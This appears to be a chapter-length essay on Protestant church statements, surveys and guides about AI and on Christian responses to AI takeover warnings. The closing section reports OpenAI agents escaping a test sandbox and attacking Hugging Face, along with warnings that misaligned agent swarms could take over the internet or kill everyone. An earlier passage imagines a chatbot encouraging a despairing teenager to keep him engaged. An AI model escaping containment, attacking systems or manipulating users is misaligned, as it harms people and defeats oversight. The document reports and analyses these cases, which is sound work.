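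The Future of Life Institute has since funded religious work on AI. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects tackling the challenges* offered up to $1.5 million in total and required applicants to propose red lines, giving the central sentence of the May letter as an example. Each group could choose its own red lines. The Gospel Coalition received a grant for teaching on AI through its podcast, conference and training sessions, and a project at Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, received one for a course to teach pastors about the dangers of social AI. The institute planned to choose the recipients in May 2026, so these grants cannot explain what Moore and Kim signed in 2025. But they are a reason to check the funding behind later evangelical red lines.

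AI safety groups and faith leaders influence each other. In *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025), Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group concerned with AI safety, says that outspoken faith leaders have boosted its work because some members of Congress "are really guided by their faith". Such politicians will probably give more time to a pastor with voters in their district than to a researcher who warns of misalignment.

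### Should companies build only tools?

Secular allies of the leaders in Rome want AI to remain a tool for practical reasons. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* defends an approach that keeps humans "at the helm". It recalls the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined people setting the goals and judging the results while computers did the routine work. In an article on interest.co.nz, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft proposes AI that achieves breakthroughs in particular domains while people stay in control. He calls this a form of superintelligence, but it would not necessarily meet the Rome definition, since a system can surpass everyone at designing drugs and be useless at most other things.

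Suppose a bookkeeper can buy one of two programs. The first lists invoices that look wrong and leaves the decisions to her. The second corrects the invoices overnight, writes to the suppliers and moves the money. The first is a tool in these writers' sense, while the second is an agent. If the agent misinterprets its task, it may pay the wrong people before she wakes up.

The main objection to building only tools is that she will probably buy the second program anyway, because it saves her more time. An employer who pays for her time will prefer it too. A company that sells only the first program will lose customers, and a country that permits only the first may fear falling behind. The tool may even gradually turn into an agent. If she finds that the first program is nearly always right, she will start approving its suggestions without reading them, and the software company will soon offer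 a button that approves them all. Licklider conceded that people might stay "in the loop" more to serve machines than to be served by them.

Supporters of tool-like AI largely accept this account of the incentives. The Future of Life Institute calls the current path of AI "the accidental result of a great race to maximise profits". These supporters want governments to change the incentives. A carmaker that added seat belts once had to charge more than rivals that sold cars without them, until the law required every carmaker to fit them. A prohibition would likewise keep a cautious AI company from losing business to a reckless one.

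They also argue that people want the benefits of AI more than they want its autonomy. Moore claims that superintelligence is unnecessary, and Hardin describes controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. A patient who needs a new antibiotic does not care whether an agent or a tool helped find it. But this reply is weaker when autonomy is the benefit, as it is for a bookkeeper who wants a program to handle her invoices while she sleeps.

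The reply about competition is stronger when the subject is superintelligence. In a study that the institute promotes alongside Hardin's announcement, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, argues that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". If Aguirre is right, a country gains nothing by being the first to build a machine it cannot control, and Moore could want America to win the race for tools but stay out of the race for superintelligence. To stay out, a government would still have to believe the argument and believe that its rivals did too. Southern Baptists had seen the same difficulty with nuclear disarmament in 1983.

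In *AI is a tool, not an agent*, Batra says the challenge will be to keep AI a tool, but he considers superintelligence inevitable and wants humanity to learn to harness it. If it is inevitable, the red line in Rome will fail, and keeping AI a tool will become a research problem of how to control a machine more capable than its makers.

Dawn reports that Moore's organization, the Congress of Christian Leaders, signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which Tegmark helped to coordinate in 2026. The signers offer a compromise, calling human control "non-negotiable" but saying that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". That would let the bookkeeper use her overnight program, as long as she chose it and could stop it. It would help less in the city whose housing officials gradually stopped overruling their software.

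## Southern Baptist guides for churches in 2025 and 2026

Most pastors face questions about AI such as what to tell a student who lets ChatGPT write his essays. The ERLC published a guide for them in September 2025, and Lifeway Christian Resources, the Southern Baptist Convention's publishing house, released a statement on AI in ministry in June 2026. Both texts describe AI as a tool that changes the people who use it. They give detailed advice on using it, but very little on what a church should do if an AI system acts in a way nobody wanted.

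### *The Work of Our Hands*

The ERLC guide begins with six principles: God is the source of all truth, goodness and beauty; he made humanity in his image; he calls people to care for creation; people need real community with him and one another; AI is "not a neutral tool"; and discipleship changes the whole person instead of just passing on information.

Under the fifth principle, the ERLC team writes that tools carry the values of the surrounding culture and push people towards efficiency and convenience. "We are discipled by our tools," they warn. This goes further than the 2019 statement, whose signers denied only that the *use* of AI is neutral. For example, a pastor who gets used to drafting sermons in ten minutes may, without meaning to, start to see slow Bible study as a waste of time. The ERLC team believes God changes a preacher through the work of preparing, so they would object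 to a machine-written sermon even if it had no mistakes.

The guide's title recalls the mockery of idols in Psalm 115, but it could equally come from Psalm 90, a prayer asking God to establish the work of our hands. The ERLC team never calls AI an idol. The closest they come is a rule, repeated in several places, that churches may use AI to augment ministry but never to replace it. This makes "AI is a tool" a demand on pastors, who are to use AI only as a tool, whatever companies build. The Rome signers instead wanted companies to build only tools.

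### Twelve scenarios

Most of the guide consists of twelve situations a pastor might face, with advice for each. The right-hand column below gives the main concern in each situation.

| | Situation | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Church planters use AI to prepare sermons | Human use |
| 2 | A ministry intern has AI summarize his seminary reading | Human use |
| 3 | Students in the youth group write school papers with AI | Human use |
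| 4 | A church member considers counselling from a chatbot | Harm to a user |
| 5 | A church planter wants an AI assistant for office work | Human use |
| 6 | A church considers live AI translation for migrants | Human use |
| 7 | A church considers AI-generated art and video | Human use |
| 8 | A member wants to train a Bible AI on church records | Human use |
| 9 | Church software gathers outside information about visitors | Harm to the visitors |
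| 10 | A member posts AI-generated misinformation | Human use |
| 11 | Professionals feel pressure to bring AI into their workplaces | Human use |
| 12 | A lonely teenager becomes attached to a chatbot | Harm to a user |

Nine scenarios mainly concern how people use or build AI, and three concern harm to people who use it or whose data it collects. None concerns a system acting on its own. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, the visitor database could count as human use, since the staff like the extra information and the software is doing what they want. Only the scenario about the teenager could plausibly count as AI acting on its own.

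In that scenario, parents find that their son has been discussing sexuality and self-harm with a chatbot. A company might train a chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot might learn to do this by agreeing with a despairing boy. That would be misalignment, because the company presumably wanted satisfied customers, not a chatbot that encourages despair. The ERLC team instead blames loneliness and companies that design AI to imitate people. They recommend honest conversation, shared access to his devices, parental controls and professional help. This is good advice whatever the cause, but it doesn't address why the chatbot talked to him that way, which someone would need to know to protect other teenagers.

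The guide mentions AI "agents" as products only in this scenario, where the ERLC team complains that companies are rolling them out and presenting conversation with machines as normal. The team means software that poses as a person. Engineers use the word for software that takes actions, and that meaning matters more in the scenario about office work.

The ERLC team considers a church planter who wants an AI assistant because there is no money for a secretary. The team thinks this could be a great use of AI, but suggests asking whether people will think they are dealing with the pastor when they are dealing with a machine, and whether the assistant would take work from a volunteer who might have learned from it. Both questions are wise, and a software company probably wouldn't raise them. But the team doesn't ask what the assistant could do by mistake if it had access to the church's email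 and bank account, or whether anyone could undo it. They write that mistakes matter more in dealing with people than in "rote tasks". That is often true of a program that only drafts text, but an assistant that can pay bills could lose the church's building fund through an error in a rote task.

The team expects AI to make errors. They warn pastors that it makes mistakes in sermon research, and they want a native speaker to check translations. They also point out that once a company has trained a system on personal data, it is hard to remove what the system learned. They recognize that AI can go wrong even when the user means no harm, but the failures they describe are almost all wrong words or leaked information.

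### The Lifeway surveys

Lifeway Research surveyed churchgoers and pastors about AI in September 2025, the month the ERLC released its guide. *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the answers of 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least once a month. They answered three questions online between 2 and 7 September, and the margin of error was 3.2 percentage points.

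| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is nothing wrong with my pastor using AI to help prepare sermons | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| I would value a sermon on applying biblical principles to AI | 42% | 43% | 15% |
| I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity | 61% | 28% | 11% |

Among people with evangelical beliefs, 67 percent were concerned, compared with 55 percent of others. The researchers counted people as having evangelical beliefs if they strongly agreed with four statements about the authority of the Bible, evangelism, the death of Jesus and salvation.

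For Lifeway Research's *Pastors’ Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers telephoned 1,003 senior clergy between 2 and 24 September. Ten percent regularly used AI for ministry and another 32 percent were experimenting with it, while 38 percent were avoiding or ignoring it. The interviewers also read out six possible concerns about using AI in ministry, and pastors could choose as many as they liked:

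- AI-generated content must be edited on the assumption that it contains errors (84 percent).
- It is hard to make sure that AI uses only reliable sources (81 percent).
- The programming behind its decisions may be biased (76 percent).
- Users do not disclose AI's part in their work (62 percent).
- AI content drawn from other sources is plagiarism (59 percent).
- God has always shared his Word through people, and AI isn't a person (55 percent).

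Neither survey asked about loss of control or about AI systems that act against instructions. The 61 percent of churchgoers who said they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity may have expected chatbots to spread bad theology or machines to take over the world, but Lifeway did not ask why they were concerned. The pastors' question was narrower and covered only the use of AI in ministry.

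The pastors' three most common worries were about unreliable or biased output, which can occur even when everyone involved is honest. Fewer pastors chose the two items about dishonest users. Scott McConnell, who directs Lifeway Research, likewise said in Religion Unplugged's *Young Urban Pastors More Likely To Use AI* that pastors' greatest concerns were "tied to how trustworthy AI's information is". Pastors who already expect errors in AI's text should not find it hard to believe that its actions might go wrong too.

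### The Brentwood Statement

On 10 April 2026, Lifeway gathered pastors, professors and representatives of Southern Baptist agencies at its headquarters in Brentwood, Tennessee, to draft a statement for ministers. *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings* (Waggoner, 2026) connects the statement with the surveys, though the drafters quote only the finding that 61 percent of churchgoers were concerned.

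Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) has no scenarios. Its seven principles are all duties for ministers, who should:

1. pursue wisdom;
2. champion God-given dignity;
3. promote truth and fidelity;
4. cultivate trust and integrity;
5. protect privacy;
6. represent and proclaim the kingdom of God;
7. model faithful leadership.

All seven principles therefore concern what people do, rather than what a system does on its own. The fifth also directly addresses harm to others, because ministers who upload a member's private details may expose those details to uses nobody agreed to.

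The drafters apply these duties mostly to the ordinary work of a church. They want ministers to tell their congregations when they use AI, to check what it produces, and never to let it replace counselling or mentoring. They accept it as an aid to missionaries but not as a substitute for them. They write that AI systems "are not moral subjects" and cannot experience salvation. They repeat the 2019 denial that AI has moral agency and apply it to evangelism, because they believe a machine cannot bear witness to a grace it has never received.

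The preamble leaves the most room for concern about unintended behaviour, because it says that technology has "unintended consequences that cannot always be foreseen". It goes on to discuss how technology shapes people's view of God, themselves and the world, so the drafters seem to have in mind the effects of technology that works as designed, though a reader could also apply the phrase to misalignment. The car had this kind of effect on neighbourhood churches. Once people could drive across town to hear a better preacher, many did, and the churches near their homes lost members, which no carmaker had planned.

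In the sixth principle, the drafters write that God controls the development of AI, so "nothing will be created that surprises Him". The ERLC team had also written that AI does not catch God off guard. Like the appeals to God's sovereignty in 2019 and 2023, these statements don't tell engineers what to test, and neither group claims that they do. But both groups look furthest beyond the everyday use of AI in these passages, and they offer reassurance without advising caution.

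The statement had broad backing. Its drafters thanked the presidents of all six Southern Baptist seminaries and of the ERLC, among other leaders, for their "cooperation and support". However, no messengers voted on it, and Jason Thacker was its main drafter. Thacker had also led the 2019 project and advised the committee behind the 2023 resolution, and he helped present the ERLC's guide as a senior fellow there. The four texts agree closely, but his involvement in all of them means they are not independent evidence of what Southern Baptists think.

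### Two meanings of "align"

The ERLC team says the goals of AI tools "will not always align" with a pastor's calling, and the Brentwood drafters say in almost the same words that the ends of technology will not always align with those of ministry. AI researchers also talk about alignment, but they mean how well a system's aims match human intentions. The Baptists are comparing what a technology encourages with what God wants from people.

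A program that writes a competent sermon in ten seconds may do exactly what its maker and the pastor want. A researcher would find no misalignment in it, but the ERLC team would still worry about the pastor. A program that sorts a church's email might learn to treat short messages from strangers as junk and delete a visitor's request for prayer. A researcher would say it had learned the wrong lesson, but the Baptists' question about how tools form people would not reveal the fault, because the program may not have changed anyone's habits or beliefs.

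These writers firmly reject the idea that tools are neutral but never mention misalignment, because they ask what tools do to the people who use them and trace the values in those tools to human beings. The Brentwood drafters say that tools push "the values of their creators and our larger culture". Like the 2023 resolution, this account does not allow for aims that a system picks up in training.

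Still, neither text rules one out. A pastor who has learned to ask what a tool does beyond what he wants from it no longer assumes that good intentions make it safe. He could ask the same question about the email program, though he would need to check its deleted messages as well as his own habits.

### Manuals for pastors

These omissions do not show that the writers think AI cannot act dangerously on its own. They were writing practical manuals, which can leave out dangers their writers take seriously. Thacker said the ERLC guide was meant to "equip pastors and ministry leaders", according to The Christian Post's *ERLC warns against use of artificial intelligence to write sermons*. RaShan Frost, the agency's research director, told American Family News that the agency wanted to address "specific issues" in Southern Baptist life, in remarks the ERLC republished.

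Pastors also needed this help. Christianity Daily's *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI* (2026) reports that only about 12 percent of pastors felt equipped to guide people on AI, while nearly half of practising Christians said they would trust it to support their spiritual growth. A minister whose members ask chatbots for spiritual direction has good reason to address that first.

The ERLC's reading list supports this defence. One of its three books is the second edition of John Lennox's *2084*, so the team was willing to refer pastors to an author who takes superintelligence seriously. Devin Maddox, a Lifeway publisher who worked on the Brentwood Statement, called it "only the beginning of a longer process", according to Waggoner.

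Thacker's 2020 book is better evidence of his beliefs than what a manual leaves out. In it he was calm about superintelligence and, according to the Biblical Recorder, a Baptist news outlet, wrote that AI "can be designed and used for good and evil purposes", which traces the danger to people's intentions. His priorities probably explain some of what the later texts leave out. But he wrote the book before chatbots were in common use, and a person can be calm about very intelligent machines and still expect them to malfunction.

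The defence works well for superintelligence, which pastors can do little about, but less well for the church planter's office assistant and the member's Bible AI, because the ERLC team chose those subjects. The team's advice about the Bible AI covers privacy, profit and the project's purpose, but not how the member will check what the system has learned before other churches rely on it, which a pastor could ask without technical training.

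## Lutheran and Episcopal statements on AI

Jason Thacker worked on so many of the Southern Baptist texts that their agreement is weak evidence of what other Protestants think. Official statements from the mainline churches, the older and generally more liberal Protestant denominations, are better evidence. These churches also hold people responsible for what machines do, but they write much more about workers, discrimination and the environment, and almost nothing about idols.

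### A Lutheran paper for investors

The Evangelical Lutheran Church in America (ELCA) published an issue paper on AI in December 2025, on the 5th, about two months after its Church Council approved the paper. The ELCA is a mainline church. Lutherans called themselves evangelical long before the word took on its present American meaning.

In the ELCA's *Making an “Issue” Out of AI*, Kaari Reierson, who directs the church's work on corporate social responsibility, explains that issue papers apply church teaching to business. Portico, which oversees the investment of ELCA retirement funds, uses them to raise a subject with a company and can file a shareholder resolution if talks fail. An investment guide is an unlikely place for a warning about idols, so the lack of one here is weak evidence of what Lutherans believe.

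The document uses a UN agency's definition of AI as a branch of computer science that builds machines for tasks "considered to require human intelligence". It also lists four types of AI, the last two being AI with a theory of mind, meaning a grasp of what others think and feel, and AI with self-awareness. It doesn't say whether either of these exists, and it doesn't connect the definition to any doctrine.

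They write that AI can fail to work as its makers intended, and can also be "abused and misused". As an example of misuse, they cite Cigna, a health insurer that faced a lawsuit for using AI to deny more than 300,000 claims in under two months without the required review by doctors. As an example of unintended failure, they cite the property company Zillow, which closed a division and laid off a quarter of its employees after its program overestimated house prices. Amazon found that its hiring program favoured men for technical jobs because of past hiring, the kind of fault the 2019 evangelical signers addressed in their article on bias.

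The statement gives more space to harms that AI causes when it works as planned. Companies often pay poorly for the human labour behind AI, and artists lose control of their work. Google's greenhouse gas emissions rose 48 percent between 2019 and 2023, and data centres in dry places use large amounts of fresh water for cooling. But according to the statement, the most worrying problem may be that users cannot see how an AI system reaches its decisions, especially when it is attached to a weapon.

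The statements come close to discussing loss of control only twice. They cite rapid progress "towards super intelligent AI systems" as a reason to address AI, and they mention that senior researchers at OpenAI expressed grave concerns in 2023. They never explain what a superintelligent system might do or what the researchers feared.

The drafters partly agree with the Baptists on moral agency. They write that decisions about war require rational and moral discernment, and that machines "are not capable of this discernment". But they are less certain about who is to blame when AI leads police or soldiers to the wrong target. It might be the original programmers, the people who oversaw the training, the managers who bought the system or the officer on the spot, and the drafters do not choose among them. The 2019 signers wrote that human agents bear full responsibility for what an AI weapon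 does, which sounds firmer but doesn't specify which humans are responsible.

The document's most useful contribution is the precautionary principle, a rule it takes from the ELCA's 2011 statement on genetics. The rule applies when ordinary risk assessment cannot handle the uncertainty and an action could gravely affect the planet or the existence of later generations. Whoever proposes the new action then has "the burden to demonstrate safety". The document applies this to AI in defence. A general who wanted to deploy an autonomous drone would have to show that it was safe, and a malfunction would count against it as much as misuse. This test is clearer than the "utmost care" that Southern Baptist messengers asked for in 2023.

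The rule has little effect on the drafters' 12 guidelines for what investors should ask of companies. The guidelines support reports on surveillance, privacy, water, clean energy, driver safety and algorithms' error rates. They don't include asking a company to show that its AI agents follow instructions or that people can stop them.

### Pride, humility and precaution

In a later theological paper, the ELCA (2026) applied more of its existing teaching to AI, and stressed that the result was neither new teaching nor the church's final word. The paper predicts that people will hand countless tasks to "smart and able agents" that will take on new responsibility, but insists that every application of AI include human beings "in the loop" who remain accountable. A bookkeeper who lets a program pay her suppliers while she sleeps would probably be breaking this rule, even if she accepted the blame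 for any mistakes.

Evangelical writers on idolatry warn against trusting AI too much. The Lutheran drafters worry more about pride, which they trace to "misplaced trust in human knowledge, will and ability". The warning about pride applies better to misalignment, because a company that is sure it understands its own system has little reason to test it. Tripp Parker had thought the 2019 statement contained too little about this kind of sin.

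The statement also warns against trusting God too little, which it says can lead to "negligence, complacency, resignation, or fatalism" about the proper use of AI. A Lutheran engineer who skipped a safety test because God is in charge would, on this account, be showing a lack of faith. The 2019 signers had concluded from God's sovereignty that Christians must not fear any technology. The two positions are compatible, but they encourage different habits.

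Under the heading of humility, the drafters observe that experts know how AI systems are built but "do not always know why AI responds the way it does". They use this to argue against the assumption that any dangers will be worked out, perhaps by AI itself. The dangers they name are lost jobs and weaker critical thinking. They do not discuss systems that learn the wrong goal, though the gap in experts' knowledge could have led them to that topic.

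They have broader hopes for regulation, which they think can guard against "extraordinary, unanticipated and unintended consequences on the human species", a phrase that covers loss of control. But they also say that regulation must rest on "specified concerns", and people can't specify a harm they don't anticipate. The precautionary principle makes this less of a problem because it requires only that the harm be scientifically plausible. Experts who disagree about whether people could lose control of AI would then be debating whether the principle applies, and its supporters would not have to prove that a disaster was coming.

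One objection to the principle is that caution can also cause harm. If regulators kept a good diagnostic program out of hospitals until its makers had removed every doubt, some patients would die waiting. Johnnie Moore made a similar complaint about nuclear power. The Lutherans partly answer this objection by calling the principle "rarely used" and reserving it for the gravest harms. It would not normally apply to a program that reads X-rays, but it might apply to a superintelligence.

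Other mainline Christians have used the same principle. In *AI*, a survey of church responses published by a conservative Christian group, Mobley (2025) notes that a 2024 report from officials of the Presbyterian Church (USA) was mostly about technology and precaution, though it mentioned AI only briefly. Mobley also found that the Presbyterian Church in America, a conservative denomination, had made no public statement on AI, so not all evangelical churches follow the Southern Baptist pattern.

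### The Episcopal resolution and task force

The Episcopal Church, part of the Anglican Communion, acted on AI before the Lutherans did. Laura Curlin proposed a resolution on generative AI for its General Convention in Louisville in June 2024. Her explanation in *Support Regulations on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Archives of the Episcopal Church, 2024) starts from the promise Episcopalians make at baptism to respect the dignity of every human being. She argued that generative AI damages human relationships because it makes people doubt everything they see online.

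Both houses of the convention agreed to the resolution. The final text, in The Episcopal Church's *Resolutions of the 81st General Convention* (2024), is substantially what Curlin proposed. Three of its seven policy aims concern deception: AI in elections, deceptive political campaigns, and deepfakes (faked images, videos or recordings of real people). The other four concern training data, civil rights, workers harmed by AI, and the use of force by armies and police.

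Most of these aims address misuse, but the one on civil rights also covers applications that perpetuate discrimination, which a biased program can do even when the employer using it doesn't intend to discriminate. The convention also called on developers to build in "guardrails and safety measures" and to carry out independent, ongoing ethical reviews. The 2019 evangelical signers had not asked developers for anything this specific. An independent reviewer could discover that a system disobeys its users, though the resolution mentions only effects on people, workplaces, democracy and society.

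The resolution also has more practical effect than a Southern Baptist one. According to The Episcopal Church's *Public Policy Resolutions of the 81st General Convention*, resolutions like this one directly guide the office that lobbies the US government for the church.

The same convention created a 12-member task force on AI, which the church has combined with a review of its intellectual property. The mandate in The Episcopal Church's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* covers AI in sermons, liturgies, hiring and academic writing, and the use of the church's copyrighted material. Like the Southern Baptist guides, it mainly concerns what church people do with AI. The task force will report to the next General Convention in 2027, according to Episcopal News Service's *Faith leaders bring ethical concerns, curiosity to AI debate at multi-denominational conference*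 (2025). Canadian Anglicans are at an earlier stage. In June 2026 their national council asked for a working group to draft the terms of a task force on AI ethics, according to Frankling's *Task force to consider church AI policy* (2026).

In *A Call to the Church for Action*, the Episcopal clergy Mather, Peters-Mathews and Fitzgibbons (2025) proposed that the Diocese of Olympia, in Washington State, reject any use of large language models in sermons, prayers, liturgies or pastoral care. They based this on the incarnation, the doctrine that God became human in Jesus, which they believe shows the value of meeting other people in person. They also objected that such tools invent Bible verses. Their proposal is stricter than the Southern Baptist guides, which allow pastors to use AI as an aid, so concern about AI in worship is not confined to evangelicals.

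### A British Methodist report

In 2024, Methodists in Cambridge asked their national conference to study the theology of AI. Their request mentioned open letters from academics and industry leaders warning of its dangers. A working group responded with the Methodist Church's *Artificial Intelligence Report* (2026), which mostly concerns chatbots and similar tools. The report draws on a survey of 291 Methodists, in which about half of the ministers and lay leaders said they used AI in their roles. The respondents were volunteers, so they may have been unusually interested in AI.

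The working group argues that Christians who define the image of God by whatever AI cannot yet do will have to keep narrowing their definition as AI improves. It compares this to using God to explain whatever science cannot yet explain, which leaves him less to do each time science advances. The group wants an account that holds "even in the face of extraordinarily advanced technology". It then quotes the theologian Marius Dorobantu, who considers empathy, forgiveness and meekness, rather than intelligence, the most valuable parts of human nature. His account may not meet the group's standard, since chatbots already imitate empathy well enough for some people to prefer them to a friend.

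The group also writes that many AI risks arise "not from intentional misuse, but from uncertainty about its operation and limits". No Baptist text rejects the misuse explanation as plainly. But the sentence comes from a section on data and privacy, and the proposed remedy is guidance and training for church members. The group seems to have in mind a minister who pastes a confidential prayer request into a chatbot without knowing where it will go, and it does not consider whether developers might also be uncertain about how AI operates.

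A motion in the Methodist Church's conference papers (2026) objected that the report had neglected "the wider context of AI in the world". After a debate on 30 June, the conference adopted recommendations that included work on guidance for churches, according to the Methodist Church.

### Justice and worship

The four official mainline texts differ considerably in what they emphasize.

| Text | Labour | Bias and justice | Creation | Worship and ministry | Human uniqueness |
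|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELCA issue paper | Job losses and poorly paid workers | A main subject | Detailed figures on energy | Absent | One remark on moral discernment |
| ELCA theological paper | Job losses kept to a minimum | Bias as a form of sin | A reason to restrain AI | Brief mentions | Image of God as a basis for rights |
| The Episcopal Church resolution | Retraining and limits on monitoring | Civil rights and discrimination | Absent | Absent | Human dignity in general |
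| Methodist Church report | Data work and mining in communities with little power | Shorter warnings | A full section | Most of the guidance | A full discussion |

Much of this variation probably comes from the audience. The texts for investors and lobbyists are about justice, while the Methodists, who were advising ministers, wrote at length about sermons and prayer. Their rule that AI may assist but not replace is nearly the same as the Southern Baptists' rule. Evangelicals also care about some of the subjects on the left of the table, since the 2019 statement has articles on bias and work. The environment is a clearer difference, because that statement has no article on it.

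The other clear difference is that none of the four texts warns against making AI an idol. Mainline writers sometimes use religious language about AI, but they may use it to criticize the economy. In a September 2026 Christian Century column, *The price of AI’s techno-religious promises*, Colton Bernasol describes a "fusion of religion, technology, and capitalism" and presents workers as the sacrifice. Evangelical critics of idolatry mostly ask how worshippers harm themselves, while Bernasol is more concerned about people harmed by someone else's faith in AI, whether or not they share it.

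### Could a machine have standing before God?

A few Protestants have gone further than any of these churches and suggested that a machine might be more than a tool to God. Insights' *Can AI be redeemed?*, a 2019 article from the Uniting Church in Australia, quotes Christopher Benek, the Presbyterian pastor who later criticized the evangelical statement over automation. In 2015 he said that Christ's redemption extended beyond human beings to all creation, "even AI". He argued that if AI is autonomous, Christians should encourage it to take part in Christ's purposes.

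Benek has some support in the Bible, since Paul writes in Colossians that God reconciles all things to himself through Christ. But "all things" includes rivers and mountains, which can't respond to an invitation, so Benek's argument depends on the word "autonomous". An AI agent that runs without supervision is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but that alone doesn't mean it could accept or refuse an invitation from God. Benek's argument requires a machine that can make moral choices, and he says only what should follow if one existed.

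The *Insights* article contrasts Benek's view with the 2019 evangelical statement, which denies that anyone should assign moral agency to technology. The signers were not answering Benek directly. The 2026 Brentwood Statement comes closer to a reply, saying that AI systems are not moral subjects and cannot experience salvation.

Neither side can settle the matter by pointing to what machines can do. If God grants standing regardless of ability, as the Southern Baptist messengers of 2023 believed about human beings, then a machine's limitations do not prove that God could never grant it standing. Evangelicals can answer that Genesis describes God making only humans in his image, and that Christians should not announce a gift God has not mentioned. This answer is strong on the image of God but weaker on moral agency, because the Bible holds angels accountable too.

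In late March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, met Catholic and Protestant leaders for two days at its headquarters. CARE's *Christian leaders consulted about whether AI is a 'child of God'* (2026) reports that 15 were invited. heise online's *AI a "Child of God"?* reports that they mainly discussed how to guide the chatbot's moral and spiritual development, but also whether Claude could be considered a "child of God". Discussing the idea does not show that any of them believed it.

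If Benek's autonomous machine existed, people might have moral obligations to it and might need a moral reason to switch it off. That could make a dangerous machine harder to control, because its operators would have to weigh its interests against the safety of everyone near it. They would still have to test whether it was dangerous, as they would with a machine that God regarded as a mere tool.

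## Answers to the takeover warnings of September 2026

Until 2026, Protestants who worried about loss of control mostly had in mind machines that nobody had built yet. That July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked another company. By September, some people who build such systems were saying publicly that AI might kill everyone. Christian scientists, ministers and columnists answered within days. Several doubted the warnings, but none of their arguments depended on AI being merely a tool.

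### The attack and the warnings

*OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) describes how, during a security test of some of OpenAI's most advanced models, an agent escaped the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. The agent then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part and found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously", according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026).

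OpenAI let outsiders examine the case. Platformer reports that two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days on it. They published 91 pages on how and why a swarm of agents had coordinated the attack. The public therefore doesn't have to rely only on OpenAI's account, although OpenAI gave this access voluntarily.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* recounts the warnings of early September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment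 research at Anthropic, agreed about the danger and put the chance of that at more than 10 percent within ten years.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in an essay that Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* (15 September) summarizes for British evangelicals. Amodei discussed biological weapons and cyberattacks, but his main concern was losing control. He warned that within a year a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in July, but more capable, could hypothetically take over the whole internet and cause a financial catastrophe. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slowdown. Seventy British MPs and peers asked their prime minister to work towards an international ban on superintelligence.

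### Distrust of the companies

Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of the group Christians in Science, told Evangelicals Now that he was "a little cynical" about the warnings. He said AI companies had launched a "'caution' bandwagon" just as their investments and proposed share prices looked shaky. He granted that AI "potentially endangers much". His doubt is based entirely on distrust of the companies, not on theology or engineering.

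The distrust is reasonable. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may attract investors. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, told his followers that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

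But a commercial motive doesn't explain all the warnings. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, a statement unlikely to reassure investors. The warnings weren't sudden either, since the heads of both companies had signed a statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction. Merrifield also pointed out that people outside the companies had been calling for caution for years. He meant this as a criticism of the companies, but it supports the warning, because most of those people had no financial stake in the companies.

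A company's financial interest in a warning is a good reason to check the warning, but it doesn't show whether the warning is true. In this case the outside researchers had checked, and the attack was real. A company that would exaggerate a danger for money might also skip safety tests for money, so Merrifield's distrust is as good a reason for alarm as for calm.

Forlini makes a fairer complaint about Coxon, who named no project that should stop, proposed no law and gave no example of a leader who had ignored a warning. His post had over 150 million views within about two days, and most of its readers would have finished it frightened and with no idea what to do.

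### Catastrophe without extinction

John Wyatt, a research scientist with the AI Christian Partnership, thinks the possibility of human extinction "seems overblown". But he has "little doubt" that increasingly powerful agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of "unscrupulous and evil-intentioned human beings". He gives no theological reason for this judgement about what the technology can do.

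Wyatt expects much the same kind of damage as Amodei, who feared a captured internet and a financial catastrophe in the coming year. Hubinger was estimating the chance of extinction over ten years from systems that nobody had yet built. Crashed computers alone would not kill everyone. Something else would have to happen, such as the release of an engineered disease, and Coxon did not explain what. Wyatt may reasonably doubt a step that nobody has explained to him, but the missing explanation makes the probability of extinction hard to estimate rather than low.

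His remark about evil people does not fit the Hugging Face attack well, because a company was testing the agents involved. But he said "especially", which means only that evil people make the danger worse, and he is probably right about that. OpenAI admitted what had happened and paused part of its work on new models, whereas a criminal gang would have kept going. Still, a reader who remembers only the part about evil people will try to keep AI away from criminals and forget to ask what is happening in the laboratory.

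### Superintelligence as a materialist myth

David Watts, a biophysicist and materials scientist, calls the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "a myth, based upon a materialist worldview". Materialism is the view that only matter exists. If it is true, the human mind is a complicated physical system, and engineers could presumably build a better one some day. Christians who believe in an immaterial soul reject materialism, so this first argument is philosophical and theological.

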